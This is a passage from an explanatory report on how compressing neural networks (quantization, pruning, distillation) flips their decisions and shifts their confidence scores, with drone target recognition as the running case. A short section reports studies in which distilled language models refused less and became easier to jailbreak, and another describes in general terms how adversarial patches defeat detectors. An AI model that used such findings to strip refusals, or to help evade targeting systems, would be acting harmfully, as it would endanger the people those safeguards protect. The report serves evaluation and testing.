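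These failures do not occur in every language model. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) recorded about 100,000 token choices in each of two models with 4-bit weights and activations. About half of the choices with margins below 0.1 flipped, as the formula predicts for near ties. Across all margins, the predicted and observed flip rates differed by an average of 0.1 percentage points in one model and 0.8 in the other. This was an easier test because the researchers fitted σ to the observed flips.

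A model's confidence is a useful guide to which answers will flip at 8 bits, but an incomplete one at 4 bits. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), which also measured flips caused by restarts and engine changes, found that the 16.3% of questions one model answered least confidently accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the format. But one 4-bit version also flipped the answers to 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the full model was at least 90% confident.

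The margin predicts changed decisions less well in small image networks. Rane compared random pairs of photographs, each with one photograph whose decision had flipped after compression and one whose decision had not. For ResNet-50, the flipped decision had the smaller margin in 90 to 97% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For EfficientNet B0, a much smaller network designed for efficiency, the figure was only 63 to 84%. The 8-bit conversions of EfficientNet had lost between 9 and 84 points of accuracy, so they had changed confident decisions as well as doubtful ones. An ordinary accuracy test would catch losses that large, and the margin is most informative about compressed models that pass such a test.

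Model size affects how many decisions quantization changes, even when accuracy holds up. Within one family of reward models, Shewale and colleagues found that the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, had 24.9% of its decisions inside the vulnerability window, compared with 7.0% for the largest, with 8 billion. On the benchmark, the same 4-bit format flipped 6.8% of the smallest model's decisions and 1.2% of the largest model's. Drones mostly have room only for small models, which have more decisions close enough to a tie for rounding to reverse.

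Counting flips works better than predicting them when a developer can test both versions on realistic inputs. With 200 problems to learn from, the formula missed the flip rate on similar problems by an average of 2.35 percentage points, compared with 0.99 for reusing the measured rate. The formula was more accurate when the inputs changed to a different data set. It was off by 0.59 or 1.10 points, depending on the direction of the transfer, compared with 3.40 for the reused rate. The formula adjusts to new inputs because it uses the full model's margins on them, which a developer can compute without knowing the right answers. Another curve fitted to the margins transferred about as well, so the advantage comes from the margin and not from the bell curve.

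### Whether rounding shrinks margins

The formula assumes that errors raise a margin as often as they lower it. *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) instead proposes that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly, according to Khan and Tiwari's summary. A linear change has the form m′ = c·m + b, with c below 1 if margins shrink.

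Shrinking the margins does not flip any decisions by itself. If c is 0.8 and b is zero, a margin of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and one of 0.02 becomes 0.016, so both decisions stand. A decision flips only if there is also an offset b or some noise. Shrinkage does make noise more likely to flip a decision: when a margin falls from 2σ to 1.6σ, the chance of a flip rises from 2.3% to 5.5%.

The evidence for shrinkage is mixed. Khan and Tiwari found that margins in their text classifier moved by a constant offset and did not shrink. Shewale and colleagues found shrinkage, especially with plain 4-bit rounding of their smallest model. But when they added shrinkage and an offset to the formula, it predicted new comparisons better in only 17 of 30 cases.

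*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined token choices with small margins. Across 372 compressed or otherwise altered models, the typical share of changes that reduced the margin was 50.4%. This does not rule out shrinkage, since taking 20% off a margin of 0.02 moves it by only 0.004, which ordinary noise would hide. Noise could be causing most flips while shrinkage mainly lowers the confidence of answers that stay the same.

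### Estimating flips from changed probabilities

Developers often publish how much compression shifted a model's probabilities, but not how many of its decisions changed. Felicio investigated whether the first measure can substitute for the second, using 802 copies of 19 open language models, altered in nine ways, including rounding, pruning and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared their choices of the next token at every position.

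The best predictor was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all options. If two options go from 55% and 45% to 40% and 60%, each has changed by 15 points, so the total variation is 0.15 and the decision flips. A change from 90% and 10% to 75% and 25% has the same total variation but does not flip the decision. Over many tokens, the flip rate was about 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore meant that roughly 3% of the choices had changed.

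Reports give KL divergence more often than total variation, but it is a less reliable guide to the flip rate. A small change in the scores shifts margins in proportion to its size but raises KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size, so the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. The ratio between the flip rate and that square root varied fourfold across models and texts. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models that came from different originals, were tested on different texts, and had flip rates at least 10% apart. The model with the lower KL divergence had the higher flip rate in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

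Tests on computer code showed limits to both rules. Felicio registered predictions before testing eight models on code. The total-variation rule held for all eight, but three predictions about KL divergence each failed for at least half of them. A second registered test used three new models and real low-precision software instead of simulated rounding. The rule held for 37 of 38 compressed versions, but the ratio on code fell below one for two of the models.

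Khan and Tiwari found a larger departure in their text classifier. The ratio was 0.92 for weight rounding on familiar kinds of question, but 1.75 across their compression methods on unfamiliar ones, where more decisions flip. An engineer who estimated flips from total variation could therefore greatly underestimate them in conditions the training data didn't cover.

### What follows for target recognition

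These results apply to target recognition only by inference. A target recognizer also chooses between labels, and its margins should be smallest when the scene is ambiguous, as when a vehicle is far away, half hidden or seen through fog. Cha and colleagues' earlier finding that corrupted photographs narrowed the gap between a classifier's top two labels gives this some support. Dutta and colleagues found that answers with small margins were more often wrong even before compression. If the same holds for target recognizers, compression would change decisions mostly in the scenes where the full model was already most likely to err.

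The mix of test images would strongly affect the measured flip rate. If margins are spread evenly within the vulnerability window, the formula implies that about a fifth of the decisions inside it flip. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of the images from a clear day on a test range fall in the window, and 30% of those from a foggy day near a town. With the same model and the same rounding, compression would flip about 0.4% of the decisions on the first set and 6% on the second, so a test on clear images could miss most of the change.

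A rule that withholds action when the margin is narrow would keep the drone from acting on many of the flipped decisions, but not all of them, given the confident answers that flipped at 4 bits and the poor results for small image networks. The full model is not on board, so the drone would have to apply the rule to the compressed model's margins, which can be wide even when the decision has flipped.

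Flips also make earlier knowledge of the model's failures less useful. Testers of the full model may have learned that it confuses a certain tractor with an armored vehicle, and commanders may have planned around that. In the opening example, compression would remove 38 of the 100 known errors and add 40 new ones on images that the full model got right. Testers would find the new errors only by running the compressed model on the same images.

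How much a flip matters depends on what the system does with the answer. Shewale and colleagues had a full reward model and its 4-bit version each pick the best of 64 solutions to the same mathematics problems. The two models picked different solutions on 50.3% of the problems, but the final answer differed on only 4.5%, because many solutions reached the same result. Similarly, a target recognizer that confuses two models of tank may still send the drone to the same place. But if compression changes its output from "ambulance" to "armored vehicle", the drone may attack the ambulance. An accuracy score would count that as one error, which any correction elsewhere would offset.

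## Pruning and distillation

Rounding leaves most of a network's weights close to their original values, but pruning and distillation can produce a model that differs more from the one its developer tested.

### Removing weights, channels and layers

Engineers who prune a network score its weights, remove the lowest-scoring ones and usually retrain the rest. The most common score is a weight's size, ignoring its sign. In the earlier four-weight example, that rule removes the weight 0.05. Its input is 3, so the sum falls by 0.15, from +0.026 to −0.124, which reverses the decision.

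Other scores take the inputs into account. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested one called SNIP in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. SNIP multiplies each weight by the gradient of the training error and ignores the sign of the result. In the example, this ranks the four weights by the size of their products with the inputs, which are 0.62, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.624. SNIP would therefore remove the weight whose product is −0.12, which would raise the sum to +0.146 and leave the decision unchanged.

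Scattered (unstructured) pruning replaces individual low-scoring weights with zeros. The arrays of weights keep their shape, and ordinary software takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Khan and Tiwari point out that this makes the compressed file smaller but the model no faster. Structured pruning removes whole channels or layers, so the arrays shrink and any chip has less to compute. When Khan and Tiwari deleted 8 of the 28 layers in their text classifier, computation fell by 29% and running time on a desktop processor fell by about as much, although they timed each version only once, on a busy machine.

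The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that keeps two of every four consecutive weights (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*). A chip with circuits for that pattern can skip the other two, which are set to zero, but other chips gain nothing. A drone maker who needs speed on an ordinary edge chip therefore has to remove channels or layers.

### What pruned networks lose

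The classic study of pruning's side effects is *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019). They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gradually removed the smallest weights during training. They repeated this 30 times at each level of pruning and compared the pruned networks with unpruned ones. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, and an image as changed if most pruned networks gave it a different label from the one most unpruned networks gave it.

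| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (32-bit) | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8-bit integers | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The smallest counts are weak evidence of harm. At the significance level Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance alone, and 16-bit rounding, which barely alters a network, changed more images than 30% pruning did. The increase at higher pruning levels is much too large to be due to chance. Some classes gained accuracy relative to the average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain, so most of the accuracy loss was concentrated in a few classes.

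The changed images were already hard for the full network, which labeled only 39.8% of them correctly. Eighty-five people examined a sample and judged that 43.6% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as one between two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. They also found that 20% of the changed images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent forgetting reflects bad labels. Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to poor image quality. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy on images with one kind of simulated camera noise was 40% lower than the full network's on the same images.

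More recent work on medical images supports the conclusion that pruning harms rare classes most. Khalid and colleagues pruned two image networks in four ways, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-ray set, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. Under all four methods, rarer classes generally lost a fifth of their average precision after less pruning than common ones did. SNIP preserved performance best, while pruning by size preserved it at first but caused a sharp drop as pruning increased. But the researchers retrained the networks after SNIP and not after pruning by size, which may explain the difference.

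Language models do not follow the same pattern. Wu and colleagues tested three of them on questions about well-known and obscure subjects after 11 kinds of pruning and quantization. Mild compression preserved both kinds of knowledge about equally. Stronger compression reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on well-known subjects, although the models still answered those questions more accurately. One possible reason is that the models got most obscure facts wrong before compression, so the few they got right may have been unusually well learned. After compression, the models' confidence often stayed high for answers that had become wrong.

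A target detector is more like the medical networks than a language model answering trivia. If its training set has thousands of pictures of a common truck and a few dozen of a local type of ambulance, heavy pruning would probably damage its recognition of the ambulance first, and its average score over all images would barely change.

### Training a student on a teacher's outputs

In distillation, engineers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. Suppose a teacher gives an image scores of 5 for "tank", 3 for "truck" and 0 for "tractor". The standard formula converts each score z into a probability by dividing exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) for all the labels, which gives 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Dividing the scores by a temperature T before the conversion brings these probabilities closer together. At T = 4 they become 53%, 32% and 15%, and the student gets a stronger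 signal about which wrong labels were close.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the quantity that training minimizes as

L = α·L_labels + (1 − α)·L_teacher, with L_teacher = −T² Σ pⱼ log qⱼ,

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities for option j. L_labels is the ordinary error against the correct labels, and α sets how much it counts. L_teacher is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor T² keeps the training signal from fading at high temperatures. Developers of language models often skip the probabilities and simply train the student on text that the teacher wrote.

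Students imitate their teachers less closely than this suggests. When Stanton and colleagues trained image classifiers on a data set with 100 classes, the student that best matched a five-network teacher chose the same label as the teacher on 86% of test images. A smaller network taught by another of the same architecture agreed with its teacher on only about 77%, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap. Students of a separately trained teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so much of the agreement came from both networks being right. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%, although on small data sets closer agreement went with a larger benefit from distillation.

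Stanton and colleagues traced the problem to training. They initialized students with a mix of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mix, training settled on a different solution that disagreed with the teacher even on the training images. When they made up three eighths or more, agreement came close to 100%.

Testers should treat quantized and distilled models differently. Each weight in a quantized model is an altered version of a particular weight in the full model, so testers can use the full model's margins to help identify which decisions quantization might change. A distilled model is usually a new model trained on the old one's outputs. It can be just as accurate and still make different mistakes with high confidence, so its developer has to repeat the original tests in full. Pruned models fall between the two, depending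 on how much the engineers removed and how long they retrained the model.

Rounding a model's weights does not change how many there are, so rounding alone cannot have turned an 8-billion-weight Llama model into the 3.2-billion-weight ChickBrain. The makers must have used another method, but it cannot be identified from the weight count, since pruning, distillation and replacing a large array of weights with several smaller ones can all reduce it.

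### Refusals in distilled language models

Evaluations of distilled language models usually measure task performance, according to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), so they do not show whether the teacher's safety behavior carried over. Developers also often start from a finished small model and train it on a larger one's outputs, so the student may already refuse some requests before distillation and could lose that behavior.

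*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six models before and after distillation of this kind. The models generally refused fewer risky questions afterward, but most also gave fewer harmful answers, and the highest rate among them fell from 17.77% to 7.61%. Two Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, gave more harmful answers. A tester who counted only refusals would have misjudged most of the six models.

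Any further training can weaken refusals, so a fair test of distillation needs a control. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) used as its control small models trained on the same prompts, but with answers from people instead of a teacher model. Where the original model refused reliably, both the distilled and control models replaced refusals with stereotyped answers many times more often than a rerun of the original did. The distilled models did so more than the controls. Where the original rarely refused, the distilled models changed no more than a rerun would.

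Even distillation meant to improve safety can reduce it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three small models on a teacher model's safe answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The small models became easier to jailbreak. Training them only on simple refusals reversed this effect in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B and reduced it in Gemma 2 2B, but all three still became worse at mathematics.

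Other results are more favorable. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a model trained on another model's data gained 25.3% in safety, though its reasoning again suffered. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but its students took on its safety features without refusing harmless requests. The outcome evidently depends on the training data and method, so a developer cannot infer a student's refusal rate from its teacher's.

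### One model compressed many ways

Most studies test one or two kinds of compression. Khan and Tiwari applied rounding, layer deletion, slicing (removing part of every layer) and retraining to the same text classifier, Laya. It reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability. Khan and Tiwari counted how many decisions flipped on 1,221 questions of the kinds in Laya's training data, 273 with a new set of possible answers, and 800 from public benchmarks unlike anything in its training. Regrouping or reordering the original model's inputs flipped none of these decisions.

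| Change to the model | Familiar questions | New answer options | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 6-bit weights | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit weights, small groups | 4.3% | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| 30% of weights set to zero | 7.4% | 8.8% | 29.4% |
| 10% of feed-forward units removed | 17.4% | 22.3% | 51.5% |
| Last 6 layers deleted | 0.9% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Last 8 layers deleted | 2.5% | 2.2% | 24.2% |
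| Last 12 layers deleted | 44.0% | 25.3% | 62.5% |
| Last 12 deleted, then distilled | 8.6% | 11.4% | 45.0% |

Every version that flipped any familiar decisions flipped at least as large a share of answers on the public benchmarks, and typically about four times the share. This is probably because the full model's top two answers were often closer in probability on the benchmarks. Its top answer was less than 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up on 59% of the benchmark questions, compared with 4% of the familiar decisions.

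The benchmarks were an extreme test, since the full model answered only 37% of their questions correctly. Language models had also written and labeled the other questions. The fourfold ratio may therefore not hold for a drone's camera, but a developer who tests only on familiar scenes would probably still underestimate how often flips occur in unfamiliar ones.

Rounding usually did less damage than removing parts of the model. At three quarters of the 16-bit file's size, the best rounded version flipped 1.5% of all decisions and the best version with deleted layers flipped 11.9%. The damage also depended greatly on which layers were deleted. Deleting only the first one changed 70% of decisions on the first two sets of questions. In a second model with a different architecture, deleting the last six layers flipped 21.4% of all decisions, compared with 3.7% in Laya, while 4-bit rounding affected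 the two models about equally. The number of layers that can be safely deleted may therefore differ between models.

A common 8-bit conversion in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, rounds activations as well as weights, and it changed 30% of decisions. Leaving one type of layer unrounded reduced this to 2.9%. Khan and Tiwari found nine 8-bit conversions of Laya online, none with a published evaluation of changed decisions, but did not test them.

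Deleting layers changed the model's probabilities long before it changed its decisions. Removing six layers raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.9% to 39.2%, mostly because the model became underconfident. A system that acts only above a fixed confidence threshold would have rejected many correct answers. Dividing all the scores by a single temperature, chosen using only the full model's outputs and no correct labels, reduced the gap to 3.6%.

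Retraining restored accuracy much better than it restored the model's original decisions. Deleting 12 layers reduced accuracy on familiar questions from 88.0% to 54.6%. Training on correct labels raised it to 88.1%, slightly above the full model's accuracy, but 9.7% of decisions still differed from the full model's. Distillation from the full model raised accuracy to 87.4%, with 8.6% of decisions differing. When only eight layers were deleted, distillation raised accuracy from 87.6% to 88.5% but also increased the share of differing decisions from 2.5% to 5.8%.

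Compression may also be unnecessary for a narrow task. Simple classifiers based on word and letter patterns, averaging about 2.3 megabytes each, correctly answered 89.9% of the questions in six tasks, compared with 84.2% for the full Laya. These classifiers had an advantage because each was trained specifically for its own task.

### When methods are stacked

Developers often combine methods to reach a size that one method can't reach safely. At half the size of Laya's 16-bit file, deleting six layers and rounding the rest to 8 bits flipped 4.3% of all decisions, while the best version that used only rounding flipped 5.1%.

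When two methods are combined, the number of changed decisions need not equal the sum of their separate counts. On the public benchmarks, deleting six layers changed 73 decisions and 8-bit rounding changed 27, but the two together changed 85 instead of 100. Some decisions are so close that either method flips them, and they count only once. Errors can also cancel. If two sources of error are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so methods that flip 3% and 4% of decisions separately would flip about 5% together when margins are spread evenly near zero.

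Sometimes the second method has nothing left to change in a particular weight. In the four-weight example, pruning removes the weight 0.05, which 4-bit rounding would have turned into zero anyway, so pruning and then rounding gives the same sum as rounding alone, −0.053. If rounding comes first, pruning overrides whatever rounding did to the weights it removes, as *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) explains. The order can still matter, because rounding may change which weights score lowest. *Semantic Retention and Extreme Compression in LLMs* (2025) argues that order mainly affects how the error is distributed, and that only further training can recover the lost information.

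Pruning and rounding together can also do more harm than their separate results suggest. Suppose a decision has a margin of 0.10, and pruning and rounding each reduce it by 0.06. Neither flips the decision alone, but together they reduce the margin by 0.12 and flip it. *DPQ-HD* (2025) proves, for a kind of low-power model that represents data as very long vectors, that the numerical error from pruning and then rounding never exceeds the sum of the separate errors. Such a bound doesn't rule out the flip in this example, where the combined reduction equals the sum of the separate ones. A developer would find the flip only by testing the combined version.

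## Target detectors and their confidence scores

A target detector outputs many boxes, each with a label and a score, whereas an image classifier gives one label to the whole picture. The drone's software treats a box as an object only if its score passes a threshold. Compression can move a box, change its label or push its score across the threshold.

### From camera frame to detections

A detector such as YOLO computes thousands of candidate boxes for every frame. Each box has a position, a size and a score between 0 and 1 for every class in the training set. The software discards boxes whose best score is below a confidence threshold. If several of the remaining boxes overlap heavily and have the same label, it keeps only the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression.

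Developers choose different confidence thresholds. *Optimization of Real-Time Object Detection on Edge Devices via Lightweight CNN Architectures* (Jabbar, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) used 0.25, while *A Performance Analysis of You Only Look Once Models for Deployment* (Rey, Bernardos and colleagues, 2025) validated its detectors at 0.50. A box with a score of 0.40 would count as a detection in the first study but not in the second.

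Testers count a detection as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps the true one enough. They usually divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and require a result of at least 0.5. The same shift in a box's position reduces this overlap more for small objects than for large ones. In *An Open MCU-Embedded Platform for Real-Time Onboard Vision on Resource-Constrained UAV Systems*, Nedelcu and Florea (2026) trained a drone's person detector on synthetic images in which the median person was 11 pixels wide and 12 high. If rounding moved a box of that size 2.5 pixels sideways and 2.5 pixels down, the overlap would be 0.44 and the detection would count as an error. A box ten times as wide and high would still have an overlap of 0.92 after the same move.

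### What mean average precision leaves out

At a given threshold, a detector's *precision* is the share of its detections that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of real objects that it detects. Precision in this sense is unrelated to numerical precision, the number of bits. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over all classes. mAP50 requires an overlap of at least 0.5, while mAP50-95 averages the results for minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

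Because mAP covers the whole range of confidence thresholds, it depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. If compression multiplied every score by 0.8, the order and the mAP would stay the same. But a drone with a threshold of 0.50 would lose every detection the full model scored between 0.50 and 0.625.

The average can also hide a large loss in one class. Suppose a detector has ten classes, and compression cuts the average precision for ambulances from 80% to 30% while raising each of the other nine by three points. The mAP falls by only 2.3 points, which is less than some detectors lose in ordinary 8-bit conversion.

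### Eight-bit detectors on small hardware

Jabbar and colleagues ran five small detectors on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, an older and weaker board than the Orin models. They tested each detector at 32 bits, after post-training quantization to 8-bit integers (INT8), and after quantization-aware training for INT8. The test images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes.

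| Detector | Full model, mAP50 | Rounded after training | Trained with rounding | Time per image, full and 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 46.2% | 43.0% | 45.3% | 142 and 45 ms |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 42.8% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 89 and 28 ms |
| SSD-Lite-MobileNetV3 | 41.5% | 39.7% | 41.1% | 32 and 9 ms |
| SSD-MobileNetV2 | 40.1% | 37.6% | 39.3% | 38 and 11 ms |
| NanoDet-m | 38.5% | 37.4% | 38.2% | 21 and 7 ms |

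YOLOv5s lost the most, 3.2 points, and training with simulated rounding recovered 2.3 of them. But the retrained versions had 10,000 extra training steps, and the comparison includes no full-precision model with the same extra training, so some of the recovery may come from the extra steps rather than the simulated rounding. Jabbar and colleagues also report testing on all 5,000 images of a standard set and taking 1,024 calibration images from the same set without any overlap. These statements cannot both be true, and an overlap could have made the rounded detectors look slightly better than they are.

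They attribute the larger losses partly to the activation function, the operation a layer applies to its sums. YOLOv5s and EfficientDet-D0 use a smooth curve called SiLU, which produces a wide and uneven spread of activations. The simpler ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The table only weakly supports this explanation, because SSD-MobileNetV2 uses a version of ReLU and lost almost as much as EfficientDet-D0.

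Nedelcu and Florea tested the idea more directly by building two versions of each of eight person detectors, one with SiLU and one with ReLU. Their hardware was an EdgeTPU, a Google accelerator chip that runs only 8-bit models, attached to a microcontroller small enough for a research drone. On synthetic aerial images, the SiLU version of one detector fell from 75.7% to 64.7% when rounded, while the rounded ReLU version scored 73.8%. ReLU gave the better 8-bit score in five of the eight designs, so it is a safer choice but not always more accurate.

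The results also depended partly on chance. When Nedelcu and Florea repeatedly trained and rounded two of the designs with both functions, two of the twelve 8-bit models collapsed. They therefore round several saved versions of a model and keep the best. Quantization-aware training did not help on their chip, because the conversion software discarded the ranges learned in training and set new ones from calibration images. In the case they tried, the retrained detector scored 48.5%, compared with 69.3% for simple rounding. The recovery that Jabbar and colleagues measured on a Jetson therefore does not occur on every device.

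Nedelcu and Florea also tested on VisDrone, a public collection of real drone images, where rounding lowered mAP50 by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. On the test images, the full model scored about 22.7% and the 8-bit model 22.4%. The paper gives the 8-bit score in the same sentence as 40.2% for a full model, but the 40.2% comes from the easier validation images. The small losses from rounding don't show that a better detector would lose as little, because a detector with such low scores has few correct detections to lose.

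Rey and colleagues measured much larger losses. They ran two YOLOv8 detectors on drone computers, including YOLOv8 Nano on a Jetson Orin Nano, the combination that Scaleout flew on its Airolit drone. Rounding to 16 bits did not change the mAP50 of either detector. Rounding to 8 bits cut it from 96.2% to 82.7% for YOLOv8 Nano and from 97.7% to 91.9% for the larger YOLOv8 Small. On the Jetson Orin Nano, going from 16 to 8 bits raised the speed of YOLOv8 Nano only from 40 to 45 frames a second, so a developer with that board could keep 16 bits and lose little speed.

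The test was narrow, since small drones looked for one type of ground robot in one room from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 meters. The 13.5-point loss may also be exaggerated. If Rey and colleagues kept their validation threshold of 0.50 when they measured mAP, they would have excluded boxes whose scores fell below 0.50, and a lower threshold might recover some of the lost points.

A detector's size is a poor guide to how much performance it will lose when quantized. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* compared a large YOLOv8 detector with two small ones on road scenes, using an Nvidia RTX 5070 graphics card instead of an edge board. At 8 bits, the large detector's performance fell from 59.5% to 45.6%, while the small ones lost about three points each. The paper attributes the difference to the wider spread of weights in large models. But the smaller detector lost more in tests by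 Rey and colleagues, and Jacob and colleagues had found that simple rounding harms small networks more. The large YOLOv8 detector's 14-point loss may also come from the way it was converted to 8 bits. Khan and Tiwari's text classifier, for instance, changed far fewer decisions once they left one type of layer unrounded.

### Objects and conditions behind the average

The four detector studies do not settle whether compression hurts detection of small, rare or partly hidden objects more than others. Nedelcu and Florea report accuracy by object size, but do not compare full-precision and 8-bit models by size. In *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, the training images contained 714,000 cars and only 3,000 motorcycles, but the paper reports separate accuracy for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists only at 32 bits. None of the four studies compares full-precision and compressed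 models by weather or tests camouflage.

Jabbar and colleagues left VisDrone out of their tests and expect their rankings to change on small, crowded objects. One reason they give is non-maximum suppression, which keeps only one of two boxes that overlap too much. When two people stand close together, a slight change in the boxes or scores can determine whether the second person is detected. Calibrating on images of ordinary scenes may also set the wrong activation ranges for crowded ones.

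The four studies did not test deliberate attacks either. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that lowers a detector's score for an object or makes the detector report something else. Attackers usually design the pattern by adjusting its pixels against one set of weights. Rounding changes those weights only slightly, so a patch that cuts a vehicle's score from 0.90 to 0.05 would probably still work on the rounded detector. A patch that leaves the score close to the threshold could start or stop working after rounding. A distilled detector has different weights, so testers would have to try the patch on it. These are inferences from how the methods work, and other researchers may have measured the effect.

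There is more evidence about poor image quality, though it comes from studies of classifiers. Cha and colleagues found that corruption narrowed margins, and Hooker and colleagues found that heavy pruning made networks more sensitive to camera noise. If detectors behave the same way, fog and camouflage would bring more scores close to the threshold, and compression would push more of them across it.

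### A score below the threshold

Suppose the full model gives a distant vehicle a confidence score of 0.53 and the compressed model gives it 0.48. The box is in the same place and the label is still "vehicle", but with a threshold of 0.50 the compressed model does not report the vehicle.

A score's distance from the threshold matters in the same way as the margin between two labels in a classifier. If compression shifts scores at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the earlier formula gives a 27% chance that a score of 0.53 will fall below a threshold of 0.50. A score of 0.70 would almost never fall that far.

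A drone's camera captures the same vehicle in many frames. If the detector's confidence score varies from frame to frame, it will sometimes rise above 0.50, and tracking software can pick the vehicle up then. But if compression lowers the score by about the same amount in every frame, the vehicle may go undetected until the drone gets much closer.

### Scores that no longer match the hit rate

In a second invented case, compression removes no detections. Before compression, 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are right. Afterward, only 80 of every 100 detections with that score are right, so the number of false ones doubles from 10 to 20.

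Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures such gaps. A tester sorts detections into bins by score, finds the difference between the average score and the share of correct detections in each bin, and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the detector also produces 100 detections with a score of 0.6, of which 60 are right both before and after compression. The ECE rises from zero to (100/200) × 0.10 + (100/200) × 0 = 0.05.

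*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) warns that the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose a detector gives 100 detections a score of 0.8 and another 100 a score of 1.0, and 90 in each group are correct. If all 200 are in one bin, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.9, so the ECE is zero. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.10, because the score in each bin differs from the accuracy by 0.10.

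ECE also does not measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If a detector gave every box a score of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but its scores would be useless for choosing between boxes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* therefore reports separation alongside ECE. For detectors, ECE also covers only the boxes that the detector reports, so it would leave out the vehicle whose score fell from 0.53 to 0.48.

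### How calibration changes after compression

None of the four detector studies measured expected calibration error (ECE). *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* claims that distillation passes on "confidence calibration", but it measured precision. At 8 bits, its distilled detector had a precision of 74.8%, compared with 65.3% for a detector of the same size trained only on labels, and both had a recall of about 42%. Quantizing the distilled detector to 8 bits had raised its precision from 71.6% and lowered its recall from 48.3%. This could happen if the confidence scores dropped while the threshold stayed the same, because the lowest-scoring detections would fall below it first, but other changes could also produce this pattern.

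Most direct measurements come from language models. According to the summary in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Proskurina and colleagues found in 2024 that 4-bit quantization with GPTQ lowered a model's confidence in the correct answers and increased its calibration error. The effect was strongest where the full model was already uncertain. The same summary describes a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found shifts whose severity varied between model families.

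Later results are mixed. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence usually changed little, though it fell by 10% on one data set for a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B. A stable average is only partly reassuring, because confidence can rise for wrong answers while falling for right ones. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* found that quantization often increased ECE and narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. Whether overall confidence rose or fell depended on the task.

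Compression can also improve calibration, so developers can't assume which way it will change. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) studied models that match images with text. After quantization, calibration often improved in models trained on carefully selected data and worsened in models trained on noisy web data. Quantizing the part of the model that processes text did the most harm, increasing calibration error by 98% in one comparison.

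A study of medical images comes closer to target detection, because its classifiers also look for one kind of object and apply a cutoff to their scores. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, quantized four image networks to 8 bits and had them label breast tumors as malignant or benign. They measured AUC, the chance that a malignant case gets a higher score than a benign one, which depends only on the order of the scores. They also measured F1, which combines precision and recall at one cutoff and so depends on where that cutoff is set.

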